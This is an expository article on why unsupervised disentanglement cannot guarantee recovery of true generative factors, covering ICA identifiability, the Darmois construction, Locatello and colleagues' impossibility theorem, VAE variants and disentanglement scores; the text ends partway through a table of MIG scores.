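# Why unsupervised disentanglement cannot guarantee the true generative factors, and why learned factors may not match human concepts

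## What it means to recover the factors behind data

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover the separate variables that produced raw data such as images. A photograph of a room depends on where the furniture stands, where the camera points and how bright the lamps are, but the image file holds only pixel values. A program that could recover these variables from the pixels, with one number for the camera angle and another for the light, would let a person read each number or change one without changing the rest. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) mentions uses in fair machine learning and abstract visual reasoning. The approach could also help biologists, who photograph cells to see what a genetic change does, because differences between microscopes and laboratories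 affect the images too. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the genetic effects from the technical ones, although nobody can measure every source of technical variation.

Most work on disentanglement assumes that data are generated in two steps, described in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020). First, a list of generative factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) is drawn from a probability distribution p(z). Then an observation x is drawn from p(x|z), which gives the probability of each possible observation given those factors. The learning method is given only x. In the usual version, the factors are independent, so the value of one carries no information about another and p(z) = p(z₁) · p(z₂) · … · p(z_d).

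This is an idealisation for photographs, but it is literally true of dSprites (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017), a set of 737,280 black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels, each showing a single white shape. The shape is a square, an ellipse or a heart, in one of 6 sizes and 40 orientations, at one of 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions. Every combination occurs exactly once (3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280), so picking an image at random amounts to picking the five factors independently. The program that generated the images adds no noise, so those five values determine all 4,096 pixels. Matthey and colleagues made the set to test how well models recover the true factors, which are known for dSprites but not for photographs of street scenes.

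*3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) does the same for a coloured scene. Its 480,000 images cover every combination of floor hue, wall hue and object hue (10 values each), scale (8), shape (4) and orientation (15).

### Disentangled, entangled, identifiable

A representation, r(x), is the list of numbers that a model computes from an observation x. Each number is called a dimension or a latent variable. Locatello and colleagues note that no formal definition of disentanglement is widely accepted, though most researchers share the intuition that a change in one factor should change only one dimension. One workable definition is that a representation is disentangled if each dimension depends on at most one generative factor. In an entangled representation, a change in one factor changes several dimensions, and a single dimension may depend on several factors.

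An example with two factors is enough to show the difference. A dSprites heart has a fixed size and orientation, and only its horizontal position h and vertical position v vary. The table gives two codes that a model might compute.

| True position (h, v) | Code A: (v, 2h) | Code B: (h + v, h − v) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.8, −0.4) |
| (0.5, 0.6) | (0.6, 1.0) | (1.1, −0.1) |
| (0.5, 0.3) | (0.3, 1.0) | (0.8, 0.2) |

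The heart moves sideways from the first row to the second, which changes one number in code A and both numbers in code B. It moves vertically from the second row to the third, and again one number changes in code A and both change in code B. Code A is therefore disentangled, while code B is entangled. Code B still contains all the same information, because half the sum of its two numbers is h and half their difference is v. A program that only has to redraw the picture could do so equally well from either code.

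*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) expresses the same idea as a graph, with a link between a factor and a learned dimension wherever the dimension depends on the factor. Code A has two links, one per factor, while Code B has all four possible links. A representation counts as disentangled when the table of links is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) or a reordering of it.

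Orientation is a borderline case that causes trouble in practice. Because it is circular, a model might store it as a sine and a cosine, two dimensions that depend only on orientation. Nelson and colleagues score "modularity", whether each dimension encodes only one factor, separately from "compactness", whether each factor is encoded in only one dimension. The sine and cosine representation is modular but not compact. Nelson and colleagues treat compactness as the less important of the two.

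Code A still differs from the original list because it swaps the two factors and doubles one of them. These differences don't matter, since nothing in the pictures determines the factors' order or units. Nelson and colleagues point out that direction is also a convention, because nothing makes a model measure horizontal position from left to right instead of right to left. It is therefore reasonable to require only that the factors be identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the data, together with stated assumptions, determines them up to harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling.

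Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, give the formal version. Take any two models of the permitted kind that describe the data equally well, with representations r₁ and r₂. The strong form of identifiability requires

r₁(x) = D P r₂(x) + c,

where P is a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries, D is a diagonal matrix, which multiplies each entry by its own constant, and c is a fixed shift. Code A passes against the true positions: P swaps the two entries and D doubles one. The weak form allows any matrix A in place of D P, apart from a condition on its rank, and then code B passes as well, since (h + v, h − v) is simply a matrix times (h, v). A theorem that establishes identifiability "up to a linear transformation" therefore leaves room for thorough entanglement.

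A version between these two allows each factor to be stretched unevenly. Suppose a model returns (h³, v). The factors are still separate, but equal steps across the frame no longer give equal steps in the code. A move from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the first entry by 0.007, while a move from 0.8 to 0.9 changes it by 0.217. According to *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022), most results in nonlinear independent component analysis, the statistical study of how to recover independent sources from a nonlinear mixture of them, recover each factor only up to some invertible function. Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, call reorderings and element-wise changes of this sort "tolerable". They are tolerable for someone who wants to know which dimension holds horizontal position, but an unknown function makes it hard to read distances from the code.

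Nelson and colleagues call a representation statistically identifiable when every successful training run produces the same representation, up to simple changes. They call it structurally identifiable when it also matches the factors that produced the data. If every run on dSprites returned code B, the result would be reproducible but still wrong about the factors. Galperin and Köthe aim only for reproducibility, arguing that nobody knows the true process behind natural images.

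Both notions concern what could be determined from unlimited data, so failure to identify the factors is not due to a shortage of examples. In dSprites, for example, the 737,280 images make up the whole distribution of x, so more images would add no information for a model that has trained on all of them.

### What an unsupervised method may use

In the strict setting of *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), a method gets only samples of x. It gets no labels, such as a note that the shape is a heart at size 0.8, and no pairs of images known to differ only in, say, position. The setting also excludes a film of the heart sliding across the frame, because the order of the frames shows which changes go together. It excludes interventions too, in which somebody sets the size and records what happens. Mueller and colleagues list paired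 samples, interventions, temporal data and data from several environments among the extra sources of information that make recovery provable in other settings.

Information about the true factors can easily leak into training. Matthey and colleagues stored the dSprites images in a fixed order, with vertical position changing fastest, then horizontal position, and so on. An image's place in the file therefore determines all its factor values, and most neighbouring images differ only in vertical position. A properly unsupervised experiment must not use that order during training, and should use the factor values only afterwards, to score the result.

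### The variational autoencoder

All six methods that Locatello and colleagues tested in *A Sober Look* are modifications of one model, the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. It consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes an image and returns, for each latent variable, a mean and a spread, so that it describes the image by a small cloud of possible codes instead of a single point. The program draws one code at random from the cloud, and the decoder turns that code back into an image. Training adjusts both networks together to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average over the images:

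E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Here z stands for the model's own latent variables, which may or may not correspond to the factors that made the image. The cloud is q(z|x), and E is the average over codes drawn from it. The first term measures reconstruction, and is high when the decoder, given such a code, assigns a high probability to the original image. The second term subtracts the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the cloud from the prior p(z), a distribution that the designer picks beforehand. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and is zero when they are the same. Kingma and Welling used a standard normal prior, in which the latent variables are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. This prior is factorised, like the distribution of the factors in dSprites.

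The KL term penalizes a latent variable for carrying information about the image. For one variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). If the encoder returns μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, the penalty is zero and the variable carries no information about the image. If it returns μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 for some image, it places that image quite precisely, and the penalty is about 3.8. A latent variable is worth using only if it improves the reconstruction by more than the penalty it adds.

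The formula also has a statistical justification. Ideally, training would maximise log p(x), the log-probability that the model assigns to each image, but this requires summing over every possible code, which is intractable when the decoder is a neural network. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) shows that the VAE objective never exceeds log p(x), and that the gap is exactly the KL divergence between the encoder's cloud and the distribution over codes that the decoder implies for that image. The objective is therefore called the "evidence lower bound". Raising it tends to improve the decoder as a model of the data and the encoder as an approximate inverse of the decoder.

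After training, researchers usually drop the noise and take the encoder's mean as the representation r(x). On dSprites, they hope that one entry of r(x) will follow size, another horizontal position, and so on. But the objective has no term for size or position. It rewards accurate reconstruction from codes that stay close to a factorised prior, so researchers are assuming that the true factors are the best way to meet both demands.

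### Recovery and understanding

Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can find the true factors from x alone without assumptions about both the model and the data. Their proof leaves open how much reasonable assumptions would help. Even if a method did find the true factors, people might not understand them.

Whitney (2016), in *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models*, distinguishes disentanglement from interpretability. His example of disentanglement is a collection of indoor videos. When somebody flips a light switch, nearly every pixel changes, but a representation with an entry for "lights on" changes only in that entry. He defines interpretability as a person's ability to predict how a change in the scene would alter the representation, and how a change in the representation would alter the scene. The two tend to coincide in pictures of rooms because people already think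 of rooms in terms of objects and lamps, but Whitney warns that they may not coincide in less familiar kinds of data. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) makes a similar point with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions in which data vary most. The factors this technique finds are well defined, but people often can't say what they mean.

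The opposite case, in which people find meaning in dimensions that are not the true factors, matters most to interpretability research, which tries to explain in human terms what a trained network computes. Much of this work consists of finding and naming dimensions or directions inside the network. Suppose an analyst studies code B on a batch of images in which the heart moves only sideways. The first number rises and falls exactly with h, so the analyst labels it "horizontal position". The label fits every image in the batch but no longer fits once the heart moves up or down. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives a similar example for sound, in which one model may have separate latent variables for speech and music, while an equally good model blends the two across several variables. Turning down the "speech" variable in the second model would also turn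 down some of the music.

The same problem affects explanations of how a network computes its answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A search of the network for two candidate algorithms found perfect implementations of both. Either would have passed as the explanation if nobody had looked for the other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces a range of misleading results to the same cause, which is that the available evidence fits more than one explanation and the method reports an arbitrary one.

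Interpretability methods have had practical successes. Concepts extracted from a chess program have helped grandmasters improve, and researchers can make a language model refuse requests by adding a particular vector to its internal activity. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* accepts these successes and grants that they may be enough for exploration, but argues that they are not guaranteed to carry over to new cases. The analyst studying the sideways-moving heart also had a label that worked. An identifiability result would have come with an explicit condition, that both positions vary in the data, which the analyst could have checked.

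## From 1999 to 2019: the proofs that data alone do not fix the factors

Identifiability results with explicit conditions do exist, and the classic ones are about linear mixtures. Suppose that two people talk at once in a room with two microphones, and that each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices. Linear independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover the voices from the recordings alone, when nobody knows the weights. In symbols, the recordings are

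x = As,

where s = (s₁, …, s_n) holds the sources, which are independent of one another, and the mixing matrix A is invertible but unknown. The sources correspond to the generative factors of dSprites, and multiplication by A corresponds to the program that draws the picture.

Some ambiguity in recovering the sources is unavoidable but harmless. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, lists the order of the sources, their scale and sign, and any constant offset. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, posed the task as a search for the linear transformation that makes the components as independent as possible. He showed that only order and scale remain undetermined, provided that at most one source has a Gaussian (normal) distribution. With two or more Gaussian sources, identifiability fails, as Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) note in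 *Beyond independent component analysis*. According to Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Darmois and Skitovich had already proved the result in the 1950s.

### Why rotated Gaussian sources leave no trace

Take two independent Gaussian sources, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2),

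which depends only on the distance from the origin. A scatter plot of the two sources is a round cloud, and it looks the same after a turn through any angle. If R is a rotation, the sources Rs with the mixing matrix AR⁻¹ therefore give exactly the same recordings as s with A, and the rotated sources are just as independent as the originals. Statisticians knew the problem from factor analysis, an older linear method, where they call it factor rotation.

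Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. Means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution completely. Ten recordings have 55 variances and covariances, but A has 100 entries. The difference, 45, is the number of angles needed to specify a rotation in ten dimensions.

In other distributions, a rotation can be detected. Two independent sources that are uniform between −1 and 1 fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees makes it a diamond. The rotated coordinates are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, because when one is at its maximum of about 1.41, the other has to be 0. An analyst who tests for independence, not just correlation, can rotate the diamond until the dependence disappears.

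Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof that this works in general, and with two sources it takes only a few lines. The analyst first rescales the recordings so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1, a step known as whitening. What remains unknown is an orthogonal matrix, which means a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Suppose the analyst is wrong by an angle θ, so that the estimates y₁ and y₂ are the true sources rotated by θ, and suppose that y₁ and y₂ are nevertheless independent. Their log-density is then a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂, so its mixed second derivative is zero. In terms of the true sources, that condition is

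sin θ · cos θ · (ℓ₂″(s₂) − ℓ₁″(s₁)) = 0 for all s₁ and s₂,

where ℓᵢ is the log-density of source i. One way to satisfy it is for θ to be a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the sources or flips their signs. Otherwise ℓ₁″ and ℓ₂″ must always be equal, and since s₁ and s₂ vary separately, both must be the same constant. A log-density with a constant second derivative is a quadratic, and only Gaussian distributions have one. A wrong angle can therefore go unnoticed only when both sources are Gaussian, which is why a single Gaussian source does no harm.

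This version of the proof assumes smooth densities and finite variances, but later work has made the linear result quite robust. Forré proves that the sources remain identifiable when Gaussian noise contaminates the recordings, if the columns of A are linearly independent and no source contains a Gaussian part that could be split off as noise. Ribot and colleagues relax the independence assumption, showing that for sufficiently general sources, it is enough that knowing one source never changes the expected value of another. If even one of those requirements is dropped, the mixing matrix is generally no longer identifiable.

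### Nonlinear mixing and the Darmois construction

Images are nonlinear mixtures of their factors. Averaging an image of a heart on the left with one of a heart on the right gives two grey hearts, whereas it would give one heart in the middle if pixels were weighted sums of the heart's position. Nonlinear ICA therefore replaces the matrix with a function, x = f(s), which is usually smooth and invertible but otherwise arbitrary. The sources are still independent, which raises the question of whether independence is again enough to find them.

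A construction that Darmois published in 1952 rules this out. It turns any two continuous observed variables into two independent ones, whatever produced them:

1. Replace x₁ by its percentile rank among all observations, y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁). Ranks are spread evenly, so y₁ is uniform on [0, 1].
2. Replace x₂ by its percentile rank among only those observations that have the same x₁, y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

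Among observations with any given value of x₁, the rank y₂ is again uniform on [0, 1]. Knowing x₁ therefore gives no information about y₂, so y₁ and y₂ are independent. The original x₁ and x₂ can also be recovered, because y₁ determines x₁, and x₁ and y₂ together determine x₂.

A small case shows how far the result can be from the true sources. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent and uniform on [0, 1]. The first microphone records their sum, x₁ = s₁ + s₂, and the second records only the second source, x₂ = s₂. When the sum is at most 1, the construction gives

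y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)²/2 and y₂ = s₂/(s₁ + s₂).

The first component is a measure of total volume, and the second is the share of the total that comes from the second speaker. Each depends on both speakers. With s₂ fixed at 0.6, raising s₁ from 0.2 to 0.3 changes y₁ from 0.32 to 0.405 and y₂ from 0.75 to about 0.667. Yet over all the recordings, y₁ and y₂ are independent and uniform, just like the true sources.

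If we start with the second microphone instead, the same construction returns the true sources, because the rank of x₂ is s₂ and the rank of x₁ among recordings with the same s₂ is s₁. A test of independence would accept both answers. Linear ICA would have avoided this problem, since the sources are not Gaussian and the total-and-share solution is not a linear function of the recordings. The wrong answer is possible here because any function is allowed.

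Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that the analyst can also start by replacing x₁ with almost any function of x₁ and x₂. Practically any feature of the data can then serve as an "independent component", with a second component constructed to be independent of it. The components need not be uniform, because transforming each one separately can give it any continuous distribution, including that of the true source. Assumptions about the sources' distributions, such as the non-Gaussianity that makes the sources identifiable in the linear case, therefore do not help.

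Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, generalised the construction. They proved that a solution exists for any number of variables, and that there are infinitely many if nothing limits the mixing functions. They also showed how to construct families of solutions. Hyvärinen notes in *Publications*, an annotated list of his work, that the result applies to data without temporal structure. The 1999 paper also gives an identifiable version that severely restricts the mixing function.

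### Theorem 1 of Locatello and colleagues

At the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* presented an impossibility theorem stated in terms of disentanglement.

**Theorem 1.** Let d > 1, and let z be a random vector with a density of the form p(z) = p(z₁) · … · p(z_d). Then infinitely many bijective functions f from supp(z) to supp(z) have both of these properties:

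- ∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every u;
- P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for all u in supp(z).

The condition d > 1 excludes the case of a single factor, which has nothing to mix with. The product form expresses the usual assumption that the factors are independent. Requiring a density means that the factors must be continuous. This is a real restriction, since dSprites has three shapes and 32 horizontal positions. A simpler argument leads to the same difficulty for a finite set like that. All 737,280 combinations of factor values are equally likely, and they remain so after any reshuffling, including one that mixes shape with position.

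The support, supp(z), is the set of combinations of factor values that can occur. For a heart whose two position factors range from 0 to 1, it is the unit square. Since f maps the support onto itself, it turns each possible position into another possible position. Because f is bijective, anyone who knows f(z) can recover z.

The first property concerns the Jacobian, the table of partial derivatives that shows how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. For a disentangled code, each row of this table has at most one non-zero entry. For f, every entry is non-zero, except possibly on a set of points with zero volume, so a small change in any one factor changes every coordinate of f(z). Locatello and colleagues call z and f(z) "completely entangled". The second property is that z and f(z) have the same joint distribution. The new coordinates are therefore also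 independent, and each has the same distribution as the factor it replaces.

Suppose each image is generated by drawing z from p(z) and then drawing x from p(x|z). In a second world, ẑ is drawn from the same distribution as z, and the image is then drawn from p(x|z) with z = f⁻¹(ẑ). Since f⁻¹(ẑ) has the same distribution as z, both worlds produce every image with the same probability, and images alone cannot distinguish them. If a method trained only on images finds a representation that is disentangled with respect to z, that representation is entangled with respect to ẑ, so it is wrong in at least one of the two worlds.

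### The proof

Locatello and colleagues prove the theorem by constructing f explicitly. They map the factors to variables whose distribution does not change under rotation, rotate those variables, and then apply the inverse map.

First, a function g replaces each factor by its percentile rank, gᵢ(u) = P(zᵢ ≤ uᵢ). This makes every factor uniform on [0, 1], as in the first step of the Darmois construction. The factors stay independent because g transforms each one separately. A second function h then applies the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, Φ⁻¹, to each coordinate, so a rank of 0.5 becomes 0 and a rank of 0.8 becomes about 0.842. The vector h(g(z)) consists of independent standard normal variables, whatever the factors' original distributions were.

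Next, multiply this vector by an orthogonal matrix A that has no zero entry. Because A is orthogonal, the result again consists of independent standard normal variables. Because A has no zero entry, each of the new variables depends on all the old ones. Applying h⁻¹ and then g⁻¹ returns every coordinate to the scale and distribution of the original factor. Altogether,

f(u) = g⁻¹(h⁻¹(A h(g(u)))).

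Every step is invertible, so f is a bijection. By the chain rule, the Jacobian entry ∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ equals Aᵢⱼ multiplied by a ratio of the slopes of g and h. Those slopes are positive almost everywhere because g and h only stretch each axis, so the derivative is non-zero almost everywhere if Aᵢⱼ is non-zero.

To show that there are infinitely many suitable matrices, Locatello and colleagues use A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a vector of length 1. The square of its first entry is α, a number between 0 and 0.5, and the squares of its other entries are equal and sum to 1 − α. With two factors and α = 0.2, the rows of A are (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). Both rows have length 1, they are at right angles, and neither contains a zero. Each α gives a different matrix and so a different f, which makes the family of functions infinite. These matrices are reflections, but the argument also works for a rotation.

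### A worked rotation

Suppose two factors, such as the heart's horizontal and vertical positions, are both uniform on [0, 1]. They are already percentile ranks, so g leaves them unchanged. Let A be the rotation by 45 degrees, which turns a pair (a, b) into ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2). The table shows four positions at each step of the proof.

| True factors | After Φ⁻¹ | After rotation | New coordinates |
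|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.8, 0.5) | (0.842, 0) | (0.595, 0.595) | (0.724, 0.724) |
| (0.5, 0.8) | (0, 0.842) | (−0.595, 0.595) | (0.276, 0.724) |
| (0.8, 0.8) | (0.842, 0.842) | (0, 1.190) | (0.5, 0.883) |

Moving the heart sideways from 0.5 to 0.8, with its height fixed at 0.5, raises both new coordinates from 0.5 to about 0.724. Moving it upwards instead lowers one and raises the other. Conversely, raising only the first new coordinate from 0.5 to 0.724 moves the heart diagonally, from the centre of the frame to about (0.663, 0.337).

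The distribution is nevertheless the same, and we can check part of this by hand. If the new coordinates are independent and uniform, both should exceed 0.5 in a quarter of all images. Both exceed 0.5 when the true factors lie in the triangle with corners (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (1, 1). This triangle has an area of one quarter, and the true factors are spread evenly over the square, so a quarter of the images fall in it.

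Rotating the square alone would have failed this kind of check, because the corners would have moved outside the frame and formed a diamond. The curved maps before and after the rotation prevent this. Linear ICA does not allow such maps, so uniform factors are identifiable there. If the mixing function can be anything, uniform factors are as ambiguous as Gaussian ones.

### What the theorem adds, and its limits

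Specialists already knew most of this. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe the 2019 theorem as a slight variation on Darmois, and Locatello and colleagues expected it might not surprise readers who knew the ICA literature. In *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) list the same function f as a standard counterexample under the name "rotated-Gaussian". *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* traces that example to the 1999 paper.

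Locatello and colleagues present as new their explicit construction of latent variables that are completely entangled with the true ones. The Darmois construction doesn't guarantee such entanglement, since in the microphone example it returned the true sources when it started from the second recording. The 2019 argument also transforms the factors without changing the drawing program, so it covers noisy images, and images with thousands of pixels but only five factors, whereas the usual statement of nonlinear ICA has as many observations as sources and no noise.

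Theorem 1 mainly affected the VAE variants that researchers were then proposing for disentanglement. These all tried, in one way or another, to make the latent variables independent of one another across the data set, and by the theorem a completely entangled code can meet that aim perfectly. Hyvärinen and colleagues add that the Gaussian prior on a VAE's latent variables makes matters worse because it brings back the factor rotation problem. Rotating the codes and having the decoder first rotate them back leaves the probability that the model assigns to each image unchanged.

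Theorem 1 shows that every generative model with independent, continuous factors has a rival that generates the same data, but it doesn't imply that every method fails on every data set. For example, a short program can find the white pixels in an image and report their average column and average row. On images of a heart with fixed size and orientation, it recovers horizontal and vertical position perfectly, up to a constant offset, without using labels. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because the programmer assumed that the factors were column and row, and the assumption happened to be right. If the rival model's factors had generated the same images, the same program would have given an entangled answer.

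The theorem also does not show how often a given method will fail, so Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models for the same paper to try to find out.

Allowing the factors to be dependent does not solve the problem. Locatello and colleagues state the theorem only for independent factors, but they expected a similar result to hold without that condition. Gresele and colleagues observe that the Darmois construction produces independent components even from dependent sources. They conclude that no fixed prior over the factors is enough for identifiability when the observations are independent draws. A prior that varies with another observed variable, such as a class label or a time stamp, can help.

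### Does the rotated model need a stranger decoder?

The natural objection is that the rival world is implausible. Its drawing program has to undo a complicated function before it can place the heart, and a sensible learner should prefer the simpler explanation.

The rival decoder in the worked example is indeed contorted. Two hearts in the middle of the frame, at (0.5, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.7), differ by about 0.29 in each new coordinate. Two hearts at the same heights but close to the right-hand edge, at (0.999, 0.3) and (0.999, 0.7), have new coordinates of about (0.995, 0.965) and (0.965, 0.995), which differ by only 0.03 each. The decoder must turn that small difference into a move of two fifths of the frame's height. A method that penalised such steep decoders could therefore reject this one.

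For a VAE, however, this contrast mostly disappears. With a standard normal prior, even the correct solution must store each position in Gaussian form, as Φ⁻¹(position). The rival is then a rotation of the correct code, and its decoder is no steeper overall, so a general preference for smooth decoders favors neither. Any preference for the correct code must come from something that depends on the individual axes, such as the way the encoder adds noise to each latent variable separately.

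Locatello and colleagues accept the objection's general point that real data may well have structure a suitable inductive bias can exploit, and they don't regard unsupervised disentanglement as hopeless in practice. They reply that the method then needs a bias that makes it settle on a particular set of solutions, and the data set needs one that makes those solutions match the factors that generated the data.

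The requirement on the data is easier to overlook. In some 3-D printers, two motors move the print head through belts arranged so that running either motor alone moves the head diagonally. In photographs of such a printer, the generative factors are the two motor positions, and horizontal and vertical position are mixtures of them. A method designed to favour horizontal and vertical position as the simpler factors would do well on dSprites but badly on these photographs, and work on the method alone would not reveal the problem.

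It is also hard to define precisely what makes a decoder strange. Gresele and colleagues start from the idea in causal inference that the parts of a natural process are not fine-tuned to one another. The rotated solution violates this idea, since its decoder contains a function built from the exact distribution of the factors. But they found that false solutions passed an existing test for such fine-tuning. The test checks whether a mechanism stretches space most where its causes are most concentrated. Solutions with uniform causes always pass because those causes are equally concentrated everywhere, and the Darmois construction always produces uniform components.

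They propose a different condition, that the effects of separate factors on the observation should be at right angles to each other, and show that it excludes many of the known counterexamples. In the room with two microphones, this corresponds to assuming that nobody positioned the speakers to suit the microphones or each other. That may be true of most rooms, but we can't confirm it from the recordings alone.

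## 2019 and 2020: what happened when thousands of models were trained

In 2017 and 2018, several research groups modified the variational autoencoder, hoping its latent variables would line up with the generative factors. They had arguments that this should work but no proofs, and the early results looked good. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, reported a disentanglement score of 99.23% on dSprites, against 61.58% for an ordinary VAE. They trained ten copies of each model from different random seeds and scored each copy three times, then discarded the lower half of each model's thirty scores to exclude a few runs that had diverged during training.

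Someone who trains a model on unlabelled data can't discard the bad runs this way, because computing the score requires the true factors. The study that Locatello and colleagues published in 2019 and extended in 2020 included the bad runs, so it shows how much they matter.

### Six changes to the VAE objective

β-VAE multiplies the KL term of the VAE objective by a number β:

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

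With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE. Higgins and colleagues used β = 4 on dSprites, which makes the penalty for using a latent variable four times as high. They hoped the higher penalty would force the model to find the most compact description of the images, and that for images made from independent factors this would be the factors themselves. A very large β prevents this, because the code then has room for fewer variables than there are factors and has to mix the factors. Good disentanglement also tended to come with blurred reconstructions.

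Higgins and colleagues did not treat independence as sufficient, noting that principal component analysis and ICA also produce independent variables, which generally don't match the factors. They found that β-VAE's axes very often matched the ones people would choose, but did not claim this was guaranteed.

In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), Burgess, Higgins and colleagues tried to explain the match. The KL term limits how much information a code can carry about an image, which they measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). They gave a simplified model the true factors of dSprites, let it add noise to each one, and raised the limit from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. Below 5 nats, the model used only the two position factors. It began using size at about 6 nats, followed by shape and orientation. This order makes sense because drawing a heart a few pixels out of place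 spoils the reconstruction much more than drawing it at a slightly wrong angle.

Burgess and colleagues concluded that different factors should be encoded with different precision. The encoder sets the noise separately for each latent variable, so it can encode position more precisely than size only if the two occupy separate variables. In a rotated code, each variable would hold some of both. The argument is less convincing for horizontal and vertical position, which always received equal shares of the information budget while the model encoded only position. If two factors should have the same precision, the argument doesn't explain why the encoder would align its variables with their axes rather than the diagonals.

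The method that came out of this work, AnnealedVAE, replaces the KL penalty with

γ · |KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − C|,

where γ is a large constant and C is a target that rises from zero during training. The model should then take up one factor at a time, starting with the one that most improves the reconstruction.

Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, objected that β-VAE penalises two different things at once. Averaged over the images, the KL term equals

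I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

The mutual information I(x; z) measures how much the code tells about the image, and penalising it harms the reconstruction. The distribution q(z), known as the aggregated posterior, is what results from laying the clouds of codes for all the images on top of one another. Only the second term pushes the latent variables towards independence. Kim and Mnih therefore left the ordinary KL term as it was and added a separate penalty on the total correlation,

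TC = KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁) · … · q(z_d)).

Total correlation measures how far the latent variables are from independence, and it is zero exactly when they are independent. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, it equals −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which is 0.14 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.83 for a correlation of 0.9.

Calculating the total correlation directly would require a pass through the whole data set at every step. Kim and Mnih's method, FactorVAE, instead trains a second network to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones, in which each entry comes from a different image. If the latent variables are independent, shuffling doesn't change the distribution of codes, so the network can do no better than chance. The probabilities it assigns to real codes are used to estimate the total correlation. *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective*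 (2024) still uses this estimate.

β-TCVAE has an equivalent objective but estimates the total correlation from each batch of images, without a second network. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, derived it by splitting the KL term into three parts: mutual information, total correlation, and the distance of each single latent variable from its prior. Only the total correlation gets the weight β. They claimed that this part was the reason for β-VAE's success.

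Kim and Mnih warned that a low total correlation is not enough to show disentanglement, because an encoder that ignores the image has a total correlation of zero. They therefore recommended checking the reconstruction as well. That check detects a code that carries no information about the image, but not the completely entangled code of Theorem 1.

The last two methods are versions of DIP-VAE, which Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan introduced in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017). Both push the aggregated posterior towards the factorised prior by penalising any difference between a covariance matrix and the identity matrix. DIP-VAE-I uses the covariance matrix of the encoder's means, while DIP-VAE-II uses the covariance matrix of codes sampled from the encoder's distributions.

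### How to score a representation

All the scores in the study compare a representation with the true factors. The BetaVAE score, which Higgins and colleagues used for the results above, measures how accurately a linear classifier can identify which factor pairs of images share. The images in each pair have the same value for that factor and differ at random in the others. The classifier receives only the differences between their codes, averaged over the pairs. Kim and Mnih found a model that got a perfect score although it did not encode orientation. It had separated the two position factors and size, so the classifier could identify orientation by elimination. Their own FactorVAE score is based instead on the one dimension that varies least when a factor stays fixed.

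The mutual information gap (MIG), from Chen and colleagues, requires no classifier. For each factor, it compares the dimension that tells most about the factor with the runner-up:

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(r₍₁₎; zₖ) − I(r₍₂₎; zₖ)] / H(zₖ).

Here K is the number of factors, H(zₖ) is the entropy of factor k, and r₍₁₎ and r₍₂₎ are the dimensions with the highest and second-highest mutual information with that factor. Dividing by the entropy keeps the result between 0 and 1.

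Suppose the horizontal position h and the vertical position v of a heart each take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability, so each has an entropy of 2 bits. The table gives the scores of four codes.

| Code | Bits about h in each dimension | Bits about v in each dimension | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| (h, v) | 2 and 0 | 0 and 2 | 1 |
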